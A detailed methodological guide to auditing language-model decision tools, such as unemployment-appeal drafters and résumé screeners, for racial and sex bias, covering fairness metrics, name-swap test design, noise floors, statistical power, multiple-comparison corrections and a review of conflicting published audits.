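$$P(Y = 1 \mid D = 1) = \frac{p \cdot TPR}{p \cdot TPR + (1 - p) \cdot FPR}$$

If two groups share the same TPR and FPR but differ in p, their approval rates can match only if TPR equals FPR, meaning the tool approves entitled and unentitled people at the same rate. The share of approvals that are correct can match only if every approval is correct or every approval is wrong. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) worked out the consequences for criminal risk scores in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*.

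The conflict disappears in a name-swap test because the same files appear under both names, which makes the base rates identical. A tool that gives each file the same recommendation under either name satisfies all the equalities between groups at once. But equal rates don't guarantee equal treatment of each file, since swapping the names could turn ten approvals into denials and ten denials into approvals.

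With a real caseload, the auditor has to choose a fairness metric. For benefits, equal true-positive rates seem the best choice wherever reliable labels exist, because a low rate means people who are owed money don't get it. But unequal rates in a real caseload don't prove disparate treatment, because the groups' files differ in more than the protected attribute.

### Getting a decision out of the prose

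The simplest method is to have the model enter its decision in a field. Nevada's appeals tool already recommends that the referee approve, deny or modify a claim, so an auditor can count those recommendations. A modification can raise or lower a payment, so the auditor can either define approval as any result that leaves the claimant better off, or keep three outcomes and use multiclass metrics, as researchers have done for housing.

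If the tool has no such field, adding one for the audit may change what the model writes. A model that has to answer "approve" or "deny" before it drafts could reach a different result from one that weighs the testimony first. In *LangFair*, a free software package for bias testing, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) argue that metrics computed without the instructions a system really uses don't represent its performance. It is safer to leave the deployed prompt alone and extract the decision in a separate step. A field also omits the rest of the draft, so two denials look identical even if one draft describes the housekeeper's testimony as credible and the other describes it as evasive.

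Trained coders, people who read drafts and label them under written rules, can recover more, such as whether a draft marks the claimant's testimony as doubtful. Auditors can then treat each label as a decision with its own rate. In New York, auditors of hiring tools that sort candidates into types, such as leadership styles, must already calculate ratios for every type. For an unfavorable label such as "doubtful", the group with the highest rate is the worst off, so auditors have to read the impact ratio the other way round.

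Coders are slow and expensive, and a short list of labels still omits emphasis and tone. Some drafts will also be ambiguous, such as "the claimant may have had good cause, although the record is thin". Labeling this draft "yes" or "no" would record a decision that the model didn't make and left to the referee. A third label, "unclear", preserves the ambiguity, and if drafts are unclear more often for one group than another, that difference is worth reporting.

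A second language model can do the coding, which makes it practical to label tens of thousands of drafts. Its mistakes are harder to notice, though, because it produces a confident label for almost anything. It may also share assumptions with the model that wrote the draft, especially if both come from the same developer, and it will then fail to detect those assumptions in the draft.

With access to the model's internal numbers, an auditor can read token probabilities instead. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and calculates a probability for each candidate. The auditor asks a question such as "Should this claim be approved?" and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

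$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Using the probabilities of yes and no gives a score, where the other methods give a label, so it can reveal that a claimant's approval became less likely even though the recommendation stayed the same. But a model may answer differently in one word than it would after writing five pages of analysis. The score also depends on the wording of the question and leaves out any probability the model gave to other replies. Bouchard and colleagues built their package around the model's visible output, partly because testers of deployed systems have trouble getting token probabilities. They also cite earlier research suggesting that measures based on output may be more reliable. An auditor without access to token probabilities can run the same file 50 times and use the share of approvals as a score.

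Every method will fail on some drafts. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of how the placement of demographic information in a prompt affects bias, could not extract complete rankings for a few prompts and published its completion rates. Reporting these rates is good practice because dropping failures can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool approves 60 of 100 men's files and denies the other 40, but approves 54 of 100 women's files and produces no usable recommendation for 10. If the auditor drops those 10, the women's approval rate becomes 54 out of 90, or 60 percent, the same as the men's.

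### Checking the coder

Whether the coder is a person or a model, someone else should label a sample of the same drafts independently. The simple rate of agreement is misleading when one label dominates. Suppose two coders each mark 85 percent of 200 drafts as denials and agree on 180 of them, or 90 percent. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on 74.5 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, subtracts this expected agreement:

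$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That may be enough for a rough survey, but it is weak support for a claim about a difference of a few percentage points.

High agreement doesn't rule out group bias in the coder. Suppose a drafting model approves half of the men's claims and half of the women's. A coder correctly labels every denial but misreads 5 percent of the men's approvals and 15 percent of the women's as denials. The coder labels 95 percent of all drafts correctly, but the measured approval rates are 47.5 percent for men and 42.5 percent for women. The coder's errors alone produce this impact ratio of 0.89. Errors in the opposite direction could conceal a real disparity.

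To test for this, the auditor can change only the name and pronouns in finished drafts and have the coder label both versions. Any consistent difference in labels then comes from the coder. A human coder should not see both versions of a draft, so the auditor needs to split the versions among several people. It also helps to measure the coder's error rate against a panel's agreed labels, separately for each group. Removing names before coding reduces the risk, but other cues to a person's group remain in the draft, as they do in a case file.

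### When the average hides who gets selected

When a model produces a score instead of prose, comparing the groups' average scores can miss a large disparity in who gets selected. Suppose the scores are normally distributed in each of two groups. Both groups have a mean of 0, but the first group's scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1 compared with 0.5 for the second. An employer interviews everyone who scores above 1. That cutoff is one standard deviation above the mean for the first group and two for the second, so it selects 15.9 percent of the first group and 2.3 percent of the second. The impact ratio is 0.14, even though the means are equal.

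Moving the cutoff to −1 puts the first group at a disadvantage instead, because 84.1 percent of it passes compared with 97.7 percent of the second group, a ratio of 0.86. To tell which group is disadvantaged, the auditor has to know how the employer uses the scores as well as the scores themselves.

New York's rules don't solve this problem. For tools that give scores, the *Definitions* section of the Rules of the City of New York replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the invented example, the median is 0 and half of each group scores above it, so the ratio of their scoring rates is 1.

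Filippi and colleagues, of the audit company Holistic AI, found the same thing in practice. A recruitment company gave them data on 77,460 candidates and the scores from ten models. The company turned those scores into decisions with a cutoff of 50 out of 100. The researchers compared candidates by sex and by ethnicity for each model, making 20 comparisons in total. In four of them, the median and the real cutoff led to different verdicts under the four-fifths rule, and in three of those the median missed a disparity that the real cutoff revealed. Under one model, candidates of two or more races had an impact ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cutoff.

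They advise using the actual cutoff if there is one. Otherwise, they suggest calculating the impact ratio at every possible cutoff and reporting either the average or the share of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Under that same model, the ratio for Black candidates reached 0.8 at only 33 percent of cutoffs.

Many employers have no fixed cutoff and interview only the best few applicants. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested whether common bias metrics predict who gets such scarce places. They used ten publicly downloadable models, from TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) to a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

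One task was screening résumés for four jobs: software engineer, human resources specialist, financial analyst and retail worker. For each job, GPT-3.5 wrote six résumés of high, medium or low quality. The researchers added names typical of eight groups (two sexes by four racial or ethnic categories). They asked each model whether the candidate was a good fit and used the token probability of "Yes" as the score. They then simulated 1,800 rounds of selection, each with one candidate from every group and one to five places, which went to the highest scorers.

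In the other task, the models graded English essays on a scale of 1 to 5. Some of the writers were native speakers and the rest were students from ten Asian countries and territories. The researchers simulated 1,200 rounds, each with a pool of ten essays, and again gave places to the highest scorers.

They measured the real disparity as the gap between groups' selection rates, and again as the same gap among qualified candidates only. The comparison group was white men for résumés and native speakers for essays. They checked how closely each bias metric tracked those gaps. The average gap is the difference between two groups' mean scores. Jensen–Shannon divergence and earth mover's distance measure how far apart two whole distributions are. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the metric rises linearly with the real disparity, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

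| Metric | Résumés, all candidates | Résumés, qualified only | Essays, all writers | Essays, qualified only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.13* | −0.02* | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19* |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09* | −0.06* | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

*Not statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

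For résumés, the average gap was almost useless whether there was one place or five. This is probably because résumé scores, unlike the fairly symmetrical essay scores, had a long tail of very low values, which can move an average without changing who comes first. The errors also varied by group, and every metric except the rank-biserial correlation understated the harm to white women. When the researchers used the metrics to rank the ten models by bias, the conventional ones often rated more biased models as fairer than less biased ones, so an agency that relied on them to choose a supplier could pick the worse tool.

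The rank-biserial correlation is the alternative they recommend. It considers every possible pair made up of one candidate from each group:

$$RB(A, B) = f - u$$

Here f is the share of pairs in which the candidate from group A ranks higher, and u is the share in which the candidate from group B ranks higher. Suppose three women each score 0.90, and three men score 0.92, 0.92 and 0.86. Both groups average 0.90, but the man ranks higher in six of the nine pairs and the woman in three, so the women's value is −0.33. If there are two places, men take both.

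The high correlations for this metric are less surprising than they look, because the simulated selections came from the same rankings. The metric can also miss a disparity. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, a random member of either group has an even chance of outscoring a random member of the other, so the rank-biserial correlation is 0, even though one group is seven times as likely to clear the cutoff. An auditor who knows the cutoff or the number of places should simulate the selection and count how many people from each group are selected.

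The models in this study are old and mostly small, and GPT-3.5 generated the applicants, so the results are weak evidence of how biased a current hiring tool is. The weakness of averages is arithmetic, so it applies to any model, but how much it matters depends on the decision. Interviews and places in supported housing are scarce, so small changes in rank can decide who gets them. Unemployment benefits have no quota, so the auditor can usually measure approval rates directly, along with error rates where labels exist.

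### Which metrics carry over

Bouchard and colleagues make a similar distinction in their package, which applies classical metrics when a model classifies people and measures sentiment and text similarity when it writes free text. The table below separates the recommendation from the prose around it because a metric that works for one may be meaningless for the other.

| Metric | What it needs | For the recommendation | For the summary and reasons |
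|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | A decision and a known group | Transfers directly | Only for features that a coder marks yes or no |
| Impact ratio and four-fifths rule | A decision and a known group | Transfers directly, but is unstable in small groups | Only for coded features; reverse the reading for unfavorable ones |
| Equal true-positive rates | A decision, a known group and a correct answer | Needs labels | No counterpart, unless experts list the facts a summary must contain |
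| Equalized odds | The same | Needs labels | No counterpart, unless experts also list what it must leave out |
| Predictive parity | The same | Needs labels | No counterpart without a correct answer for each coded feature |
| Calibration | A score, a known group and a correct answer | Needs labels, plus token probabilities or repeated runs | No counterpart; "probably" has no fixed numerical value |
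| Average score gap | A score and a known group | Transfers if there is a score, but can miss who gets selected | No counterpart without a coder's rating |
| Rank-biserial correlation | A ranking and a known group | Transfers if the tool ranks or scores people | No counterpart without a coder's rating |

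## Design a name-swap test

The name-swap test is older than language models. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. They assigned the names at random, so the same résumé might go out under Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington. Résumés with white-sounding names got a callback 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with Black-sounding names. Because the assignment was random, the strength of the résumés could not explain the gap.

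*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) repeated the experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. The study covered up to 125 jobs at each company, enough to estimate every company's gap separately. Men and women had nearly equal contact rates overall, but only because some companies favored men and others favored women. An agency that pools all its files could miss the same pattern, for example if its tool favors women in caregiving appeals and men in layoff cases.

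Unlike these employers, a model can be tested on the same file under every name, so differences between files don't affect the comparison. But it can also give different answers to the same file under the same name, and much of the design below deals with that variation.

### The procedure in order

1. Draw real past files at random within each type of case, or write realistic ones if privacy rules prevent this. Then add extra borderline files, because a name is unlikely to change the outcome of a hopeless claim or a certain one. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 83 percent of the ads led to no callback for anyone, so they revealed nothing about race. To find borderline files, run each candidate several times without a name and keep those where the recommendation varies. Leave these screening runs out of the later analysis.

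2. Remove other identity cues or make them agree with the name, and make the same edits in every version. Besides the changes described earlier, Gaebler and colleagues blanked out the location of jobs that applicants held during college, since it could contradict the substituted college. Names also appear where a simple search misses them, such as in an email address, a relative's surname or the manager's testimony.

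3. Choose several names for each group, using the criteria in the next part.

4. Cross every name with every file. With 400 files and 20 names in each of two groups, one round takes 16,000 drafts. If that costs too much, give each file the same number of names from every group.

5. Run the system as caseworkers use it, with the deployed prompt, settings and output format, since a change of format can change the result. Start a new session for each draft. If the tool looks up earlier appeals, as Nevada's does, save what it retrieves, because the name might affect the search. Shuffle the order of the names so that a model update halfway through affects all groups alike.

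6. Repeat some runs with nothing changed. Where the software accepts a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, use the same seed for both names to reduce noise. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, did this, but two of the hosted models they tested did not support seeds.

7. Fix the main comparison and the smallest gap that matters before looking at any results. Then analyze by pairs, comparing each file with itself under the other name.

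Young and Matthews also show why a pilot is worth running. They removed the patient's own pain rating from their cases before the main test because the models' assessments had anchored on it in the pilot. A supervisor's recommended outcome in an unemployment file might need to be removed for the same reason.

### What a name signals besides race and sex

The names Emily and Lakisha differ in class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth records to find the share of mothers of children with each name who had finished high school. The share averaged 91.7 percent for the white women's names in their experiment and 61.0 percent for the Black women's names. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, drew on five studies and found that people infer class from such names. *An Empirical Justification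 for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (2017) had defended using these names with data from an audit study. That defense depends on the assumption that people respond only to the race a name suggests.

An auditor can test the class explanation by comparing names within the same race and sex. If employers had been reacting to class, names typical of people with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks. Bertrand and Mullainathan found the opposite tendency in all four groups of names, although none of the correlations was statistically significant. Kline and colleagues also detected no differences among first names of the same race and sex.

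It also helps to choose names that are closer in social class. In the same birth records, 96.6 percent of Emilys' mothers had finished high school, compared with 55.6 percent of Lakishas'. The figures for Carrie and Aisha are 80.7 and 77.2 percent. Class may be a weak legal defense anyway, since Kline and colleagues expect courts to see a pretext when an employer says it penalized Black names because of assumptions about productivity.

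Names signal age too. Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most do so strongly, that people are much more likely to read older-sounding names as white, and that birth records are a poor guide to how old a name sounds. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between two first names to fill a blank in a sentence. The name's gender affected the choice most, followed by its age, popularity and race, in that order. This result may not carry over to claim decisions, but an auditor who ignores age and popularity could easily mistake their effects for effects of race.

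A test that uses rare names needs a separate control for rarity. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared ten upper-class Chilean surnames with ten common ones and ten rare ones that carry no class label. Without the rare surnames, a reaction to unfamiliar words could have looked like a reaction to status. Spelling can also have an effect. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) found that inserting invented strings changed a search model's scores about as much as swapping names did.

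*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides the most useful starting point for American names, a database of the race that people perceive in 1,000 first names and 21 last names. It also includes ratings of 336 of the first names on 26 social and personal traits, including how foreign a name sounds. The auditor can shortlist names that most people assign to the intended group, then match the groups on class, age and foreignness.

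S. Michael Gaddis measured perceived race in 2017, but *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) notes that his study doesn't rate individual names for perceived class. Names he validated for race may therefore still differ in perceived class. Birth records alone aren't enough for choosing names. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked 30 people about each name and dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not perceive them as Black, even though both names are statistically distinctive.

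First and last names have to fit together. Gaebler and colleagues took 20 real full names per group from North Carolina's voter file, partly to avoid pairing a first name from one Asian ethnicity with a surname from another. *AgentFairBench* (2026) used the same surnames for the men and women of each racial group, so that where possible only the first name signaled sex.

Most of these lists are American, so an English council would have to validate its own. The lists also record what people perceive, so the auditor should still repeat Gaebler and colleagues' check of which group the model infers.

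### The noise floor

Let p be the probability that the tool approves a particular file on one run. Two runs under the same name then disagree with probability

$$f = 2p(1-p)$$

If a model decides the same file twice in independent runs, with the name unchanged, the two decisions can differ by chance. They differ half the time for a file with a 50 percent chance of approval, and 9.5 percent of the time for one with a 95 percent chance. The average of this rate over all files is the noise floor, which is the flip rate to expect from a name swap if names have no effect.

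In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often models making medical decisions disagree with themselves when given the same case again. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each, and their main model disagreed with itself in 8.7 percent of comparisons. Across six models, this rate, the instability floor, ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, and neither developer nor size predicted it. It also varied by decision, from 2.2 percent for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9 percent for advising caution about controlled substances, for which the prompt gave no criteria. "Good cause" is similarly open to interpretation, so an auditor should measure the floor separately for each kind of decision.

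Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero eliminated disagreement between repeated runs in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but repeated runs of a hosted model still disagreed 2.3 percent of the time. Testing at zero also means testing a different system unless the agency uses the same setting. Suppose a name moves a file's chance of approval from 49 to 51 percent. At temperature zero this could flip the recommendation every time, but at the normal setting it would do so for only about two claimants in a hundred. Taking a majority vote over five runs has the same drawback, because a claimant gets only one draft.

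Bellibatlu and colleagues also worked out how the floor relates to the flips in a name swap. If p_A and p_B are a file's chances of approval under two names, and f_A and f_B are the noise floors, the expected flip rate is

$$d = \frac{f_A + f_B}{2} + (p_A - p_B)^2$$

The flip rate rises with the square of the name's effect on the chance of approval, so a name that cuts a claimant's chance by 10 points adds only 1 point to the flip rate. A flip rate close to the noise floor therefore doesn't show that a tool is unbiased. To find directional bias, the auditor has to count how many flips favor each group.

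Identical reruns show how much the drafts vary when nothing changes. To test how sensitive the tool is to names in general, an auditor can also swap names within a group. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier audit by Young and Matthews, replaced Keisha with Aaliyah. If this changes as many drafts as replacing Keisha with Emily, the tool may be reacting to any change of name. An auditor can also include a version with no name, since one model in Abdullah X's test gave lower scores whenever a file had a name, whatever the surname.

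### An example with 400 files

Suppose an agency runs 400 unemployment appeals through the tool twice, once under name A and once under name B. The tool approves 178 appeals under both names, denies 178 under both, approves 30 only under A, and approves 14 only under B.

That makes 208 approvals under A and 192 under B, a gap of 16 files or 4 percentage points. The impact ratio is 0.92, well above 0.8, so the four-fifths rule would miss this gap even though the files are identical.

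Only the 44 files that flipped contain information about direction. If the name made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from even. With b and c as the two counts,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-14)^2}{44} = 5.8$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.016. The exact version of the test, which treats the flips as 44 coin tosses, gives 0.023. The standard error of the gap is

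$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{44 - 0.64}}{400} = 0.0165$$

The 95 percent interval therefore runs from about 0.8 to 7.2 points.

Now the agency runs all 400 files again with the names unchanged, and 36 recommendations flip. That is a noise floor of 9 percent, compared with the 11 percent, or 44 files, that flipped between names. Most of the 44 flips may therefore be noise, and reporting that the name "changed 44 decisions" would be misleading. But noise should push about as many files toward A as toward B, so it doesn't easily explain a split of 30 to 14.

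The two flip rates, 9 and 11 percent, are too close to show anything by themselves. If the name had shifted every file's chance of approval by 4 points, it would have added less than one flip in 400, by the formula above. If the 44 flips had split 22 to 22, there would be no evidence of directional bias, and a flip rate well above the floor would then point to instability.

This result concerns only two names. Name B might sound old, poor, or just unusual, so the agency can't tell from this test whether other names from the same group would do as badly. The gap may also be smaller across the whole caseload. If all 400 files were borderline, only a tenth of appeals are, and names have no effect on the rest, the overall gap is 0.4 points. The agency should report both figures, because the overall gap understates the effect on claimants with close cases.

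### How many files and names

The number of files needed to detect a gap Δ depends on the flip rate d. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level,

$$n \approx \frac{2.80^2 \,(d - \Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the chance of detection. With a flip rate of 11 percent, detecting a gap of 1 percentage point requires about 8,600 files, each run once under each name. A tool as consistent as the best in Bellibatlu and colleagues' panel would need about 2,000 files, and one as inconsistent as the worst would need about 18,600.

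The same formula can be solved for the smallest gap that a test can reliably detect, which Young and Matthews reported for each of their comparisons. For the agency's 400 files, it is 4.6 points. If the true gap were 1 point, the test would have only about a 9 percent chance of detecting it. With 44 flips, an estimated gap must be at least 3.5 points to be significant, so any significant estimate would greatly overstate a true gap of 1 point. The agency's own estimate of 4 points may be too high for the same reason.

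Repeated runs help when files are scarce. Averaging ten runs under each name divides the noise by ten but doesn't reduce real differences in how strongly the name affects each file. By a rough estimate, the noise in the example would fall from 0.09 to 0.009, while the real differences would still contribute 0.02. Detecting a 1-point gap would then take about 2,300 files instead of 8,600, but about 45,000 drafts instead of 17,000. An agency with plenty of old appeals should therefore use more files before it adds repeats.

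Adding files does not make up for using too few names. Suppose approval rates for names within the same group vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the auditor compares one name from each group, the estimated gap between the groups has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, however many files the auditor runs. With 20 names per group, that minimum falls to 0.3 points.

The variation may be much smaller in practice. Gaebler and colleagues found that particular names had little effect beyond the group they signaled. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found the same using 40 full names, five for each combination of race and sex. But an auditor can't know beforehand whether this holds for a new tool, and rotating 20 names through the files takes no more runs than using one.

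The files also limit how far the result applies. If all 400 appeals involve people who quit, the test doesn't measure how the tool treats people fired for misconduct. Vohra and Ravikiran put each name on the same 12 profiles in each field they studied. They dropped each profile in turn to check that no single one accounted for the result, but 12 profiles represent only a few of the situations a real tool will handle.

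### Analyzing many names and groups

McNemar's test handles two names and one run of each. With many names, a mixed-effects model can estimate the group gap while allowing for differences between files and between names. Let y be the outcome for file i under name j on run r, and let G be 1 if the name signals group B and 0 if it signals group A:

$$y_{ijr} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G_j + u_i + w_i G_j + v_j + \varepsilon_{ijr}$$

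The average gap is β₁. The term u accounts for some files being easier to approve than others, and w accounts for the gap varying between files. The effect of the particular name is v, and ε is the remaining noise. The terms u, w and v are random effects, meaning the statistical model treats the files and names as samples from larger populations, so the interval around β₁ reflects how much the result might change with other files and names. For yes-or-no outcomes, auditors often use a logistic version.

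These models can be hard to fit because each name belongs to only one group, so name effects may be difficult to separate from group effects. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's analyses, the model assigned the variation to names and produced an interval five times as wide as the one from an earlier sample, although the new sample was four times as large. They replaced it with a simpler model that grouped the errors by set of applications. Refitting the model with each name left out in turn is another good check. When they did this, none of their main estimates moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

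An audit of four racial groups and two sexes has seven other groups to compare with white men, and the number of comparisons grows quickly if the audit covers several models and types of decision. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their larger study. At the 5 percent level, about 69 would look significant even if every model treated all groups the same.

The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. The smallest of m p-values has to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. If the agency's p-value of 0.016 were the smallest of seven, it would no longer be significant, because it would have to be below 0.007. An agency that names one main comparison in advance doesn't need to apply the correction to it.

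The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, which suits a search for problems that someone will investigate further. Kline and colleagues used a related method to flag 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and they expected about one of the 23 to be flagged by mistake.

### Planted controls and equivalence margins

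An auditor needs to know that a test can detect a disparity before trusting a result of no difference. The auditor can check this with a planted control, which is a disparity of known size that the auditor inserts. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in rankings of emergency patients. They recovered a disparity of 0.48 positions when they had planted 0.50, and 0.19 when they had planted 0.25. When they planted 0.10, they recovered 0.08, but the interval ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so the test couldn't reliably detect a disparity that small.

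The simplest way to plant a disparity is to change the recorded outcomes, for instance by turning approvals into denials for 2 percent of the files under name B, but this checks only the statistics. An auditor can check the whole process, including the person or model that codes the drafts, by instructing a test copy of the tool to doubt claimants with certain names. An auditor can also check that the tool responds to differences that ought to matter, because a tool that gives everyone the same rating will pass any name-swap test. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of résumé screening, included such a check of whether the models recognized stronger candidates.

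If the agency's flips had split evenly, 22 to 22, the estimated gap would have been zero, but its 90 percent interval would have run from −2.7 to 2.7 points. The data would still have been compatible with a gap large enough that hundreds of people would lose their benefits.

An equivalence test checks whether the gap is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the 5 percent level, the gap passes if its entire 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the margin. With a margin of 1 point either way, the even split would fail because the test is too imprecise. The original split of 30 to 14 has a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 6.7 points, all outside the margin, which is evidence of a gap larger than the agency had decided to tolerate.

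Somebody has to set the margin by deciding how large a gap is tolerable, because statistics can't determine that. In a group with 10,000 appeals a year, a gap of 1 percentage point means 100 people are denied who would otherwise have been approved.

A margin stated in standard deviations can be larger than it sounds. Abdullah X set a margin of 0.10 standard deviations for scores, and five of eight models met it. For a tool that approves half of all claims, 0.10 standard deviations is 5 percentage points, so the agency's 4-point gap would fall within that margin. Young and Matthews first allowed a difference of 1 point on a 10-point pain scale, then added tighter margins because they considered the first one generous. In their smaller study, they could rule out a large difference in pain ratings but not a gap of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations, so each outcome needs its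 own equivalence test.

### Common design errors

Many design errors leave signs that an auditor can look for.

| Error | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| One name per group | The gap shrinks or reverses when another name from the same group replaces the first |
| Names that differ in class, age or rarity | Within a group, approval rises or falls with that trait |
| Leftover cues that contradict the name | When asked for the claimant's race or sex, the model answers wrongly or inconsistently |
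| Mostly clear-cut files | Nearly every file gets the same outcome under every name, and the test misses a planted disparity |
| No reruns under the same name | The report gives a flip rate with no baseline, and the flips may split about evenly |
| Groups run on different days | Same-name reruns from the two days also differ |
| Treating every run as independent | The interval keeps shrinking as runs accumulate, although the files and names stay the same |
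| Discarding unusable drafts | The share of missing recommendations differs between groups |
| Too few files | Even the most lopsided result possible can't reach the corrected threshold |
| Choosing the comparison after seeing the results | The reported gap is not in the plan and fades in a fresh sample |

A name-swap test can have far fewer independent samples than swaps. Kong ran 55,440 name swaps but built them from 60 first names and 14 templates, and warned that they were not independent samples. Young and Matthews's smaller study had only six cases, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.031 when they treated the case as the unit of analysis. No result could have been significant after correcting for seven comparisons, and they relied on a set of 50 cases instead.

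Vohra and Ravikiran made a more serious mistake in a side test of whether rewording the prompt affects bias, and they published it in full. Their schedule accidentally assigned weaker applications to the Black names. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96 out of 5, while the ones with white names averaged 3.39. The new wording therefore seemed to produce a penalty of 0.32, but the wording effect was 0.01 when they compared the groups on the same applications. An auditor can catch this error by scoring the applications without names and checking that each group received equally strong ones.

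In a pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a model declined one of the prompts for the reference patient, and they sent it again with an added explanation that the cases were invented. The other patients' prompts lacked this explanation, so the wording could have caused differences at that step. They also did a rerun with an identical patient description, and 5 of its 24 decisions changed, compared with 6 for the largest change of identity. They wrote that without the rerun, those six changes would have looked like their first demographic finding.

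## Interpret conflicting name-swap results

Some name-swap tests of language models have found advantages for White applicants, Black applicants, men or women, while others have found no advantage for any group. Results can conflict even for the same model. In Gaebler and colleagues' test on teaching applications, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rated women and minority applicants somewhat higher. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found that GPT-3.5 favored White applicants and men. An agency that looked up only one study before buying a tool could be reassured or alarmed, depending on which study it found.

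### Early studies

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Claude 2.0, a model from their own company, Anthropic. They asked it 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a mortgage, welfare benefits or public housing, and "yes" always favored the person. When the question stated the person's race and gender, Claude 2.0 was more likely to say yes to women, non-binary people and non-White people, and less likely to say yes to people over 60. When only a name signaled race and gender, the effects were much smaller, and the advantage for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

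Gaebler and colleagues found a similar pattern across eight models, and an expanded version of their study covered 11. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes the differences as often just a few percentage points. In GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers replaced the racially diverse Texas school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, and also when they told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines.

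*Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) found a disadvantage for Hispanic men instead. Five models wrote emails telling applicants the outcome of their job applications. The prompt didn't state the outcome, so the model had to choose one. Across more than two million emails, acceptance rates for the most and least accepted groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Hispanic men had the lowest acceptance rate in three of the five models.

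Those prompts contained no résumé, only a first name, usually a job title, and sometimes a phrase about qualifications. Small changes to that phrase changed how the groups ranked by acceptance rate. When the prompt left it out, a Mistral model accepted 77.3 percent of White women and 76.5 percent of White men. When the prompt called the applicant "somewhat qualified", those rates fell to 42.9 and 52.8 percent. A name probably matters more when the model has little else to go on, so these results are weak evidence about a tool that reads a long case file.

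Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested software that searches for résumés matching a job description. An embedding model converts each résumé and the job description into lists of numbers, and the system retrieves the résumés whose numbers are closest to the job's, without assessing applicants or giving reasons. Across three such models and nine occupations, the models significantly favored résumés with White names in 85.1 percent of tests and those with Black names in 8.6 percent.

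Whether White or Black names came out ahead depended on how common the names were. To reflect the US population, the researchers had chosen White names that appear about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. When they matched the frequencies instead, Black names came out ahead in 51.9 percent of tests and White names in 22.2 percent. These results are relevant to a recruiter's search engine or the part of a drafting tool that looks up earlier cases, but they don't show how a model would assess a file it has read.

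### Newer models and post-training

Gao and colleagues adapted Kline and colleagues' field experiment to 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They matched invented applicants to 6,006 real job postings and asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names and four showed no significant gap, though two of the nine results would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

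| Model and release date | Race gap, in points | Black–White pairs with different decisions | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | White +2.12 | 5.8% | Men +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | Not significant | 9.5% | Women +5.80 |
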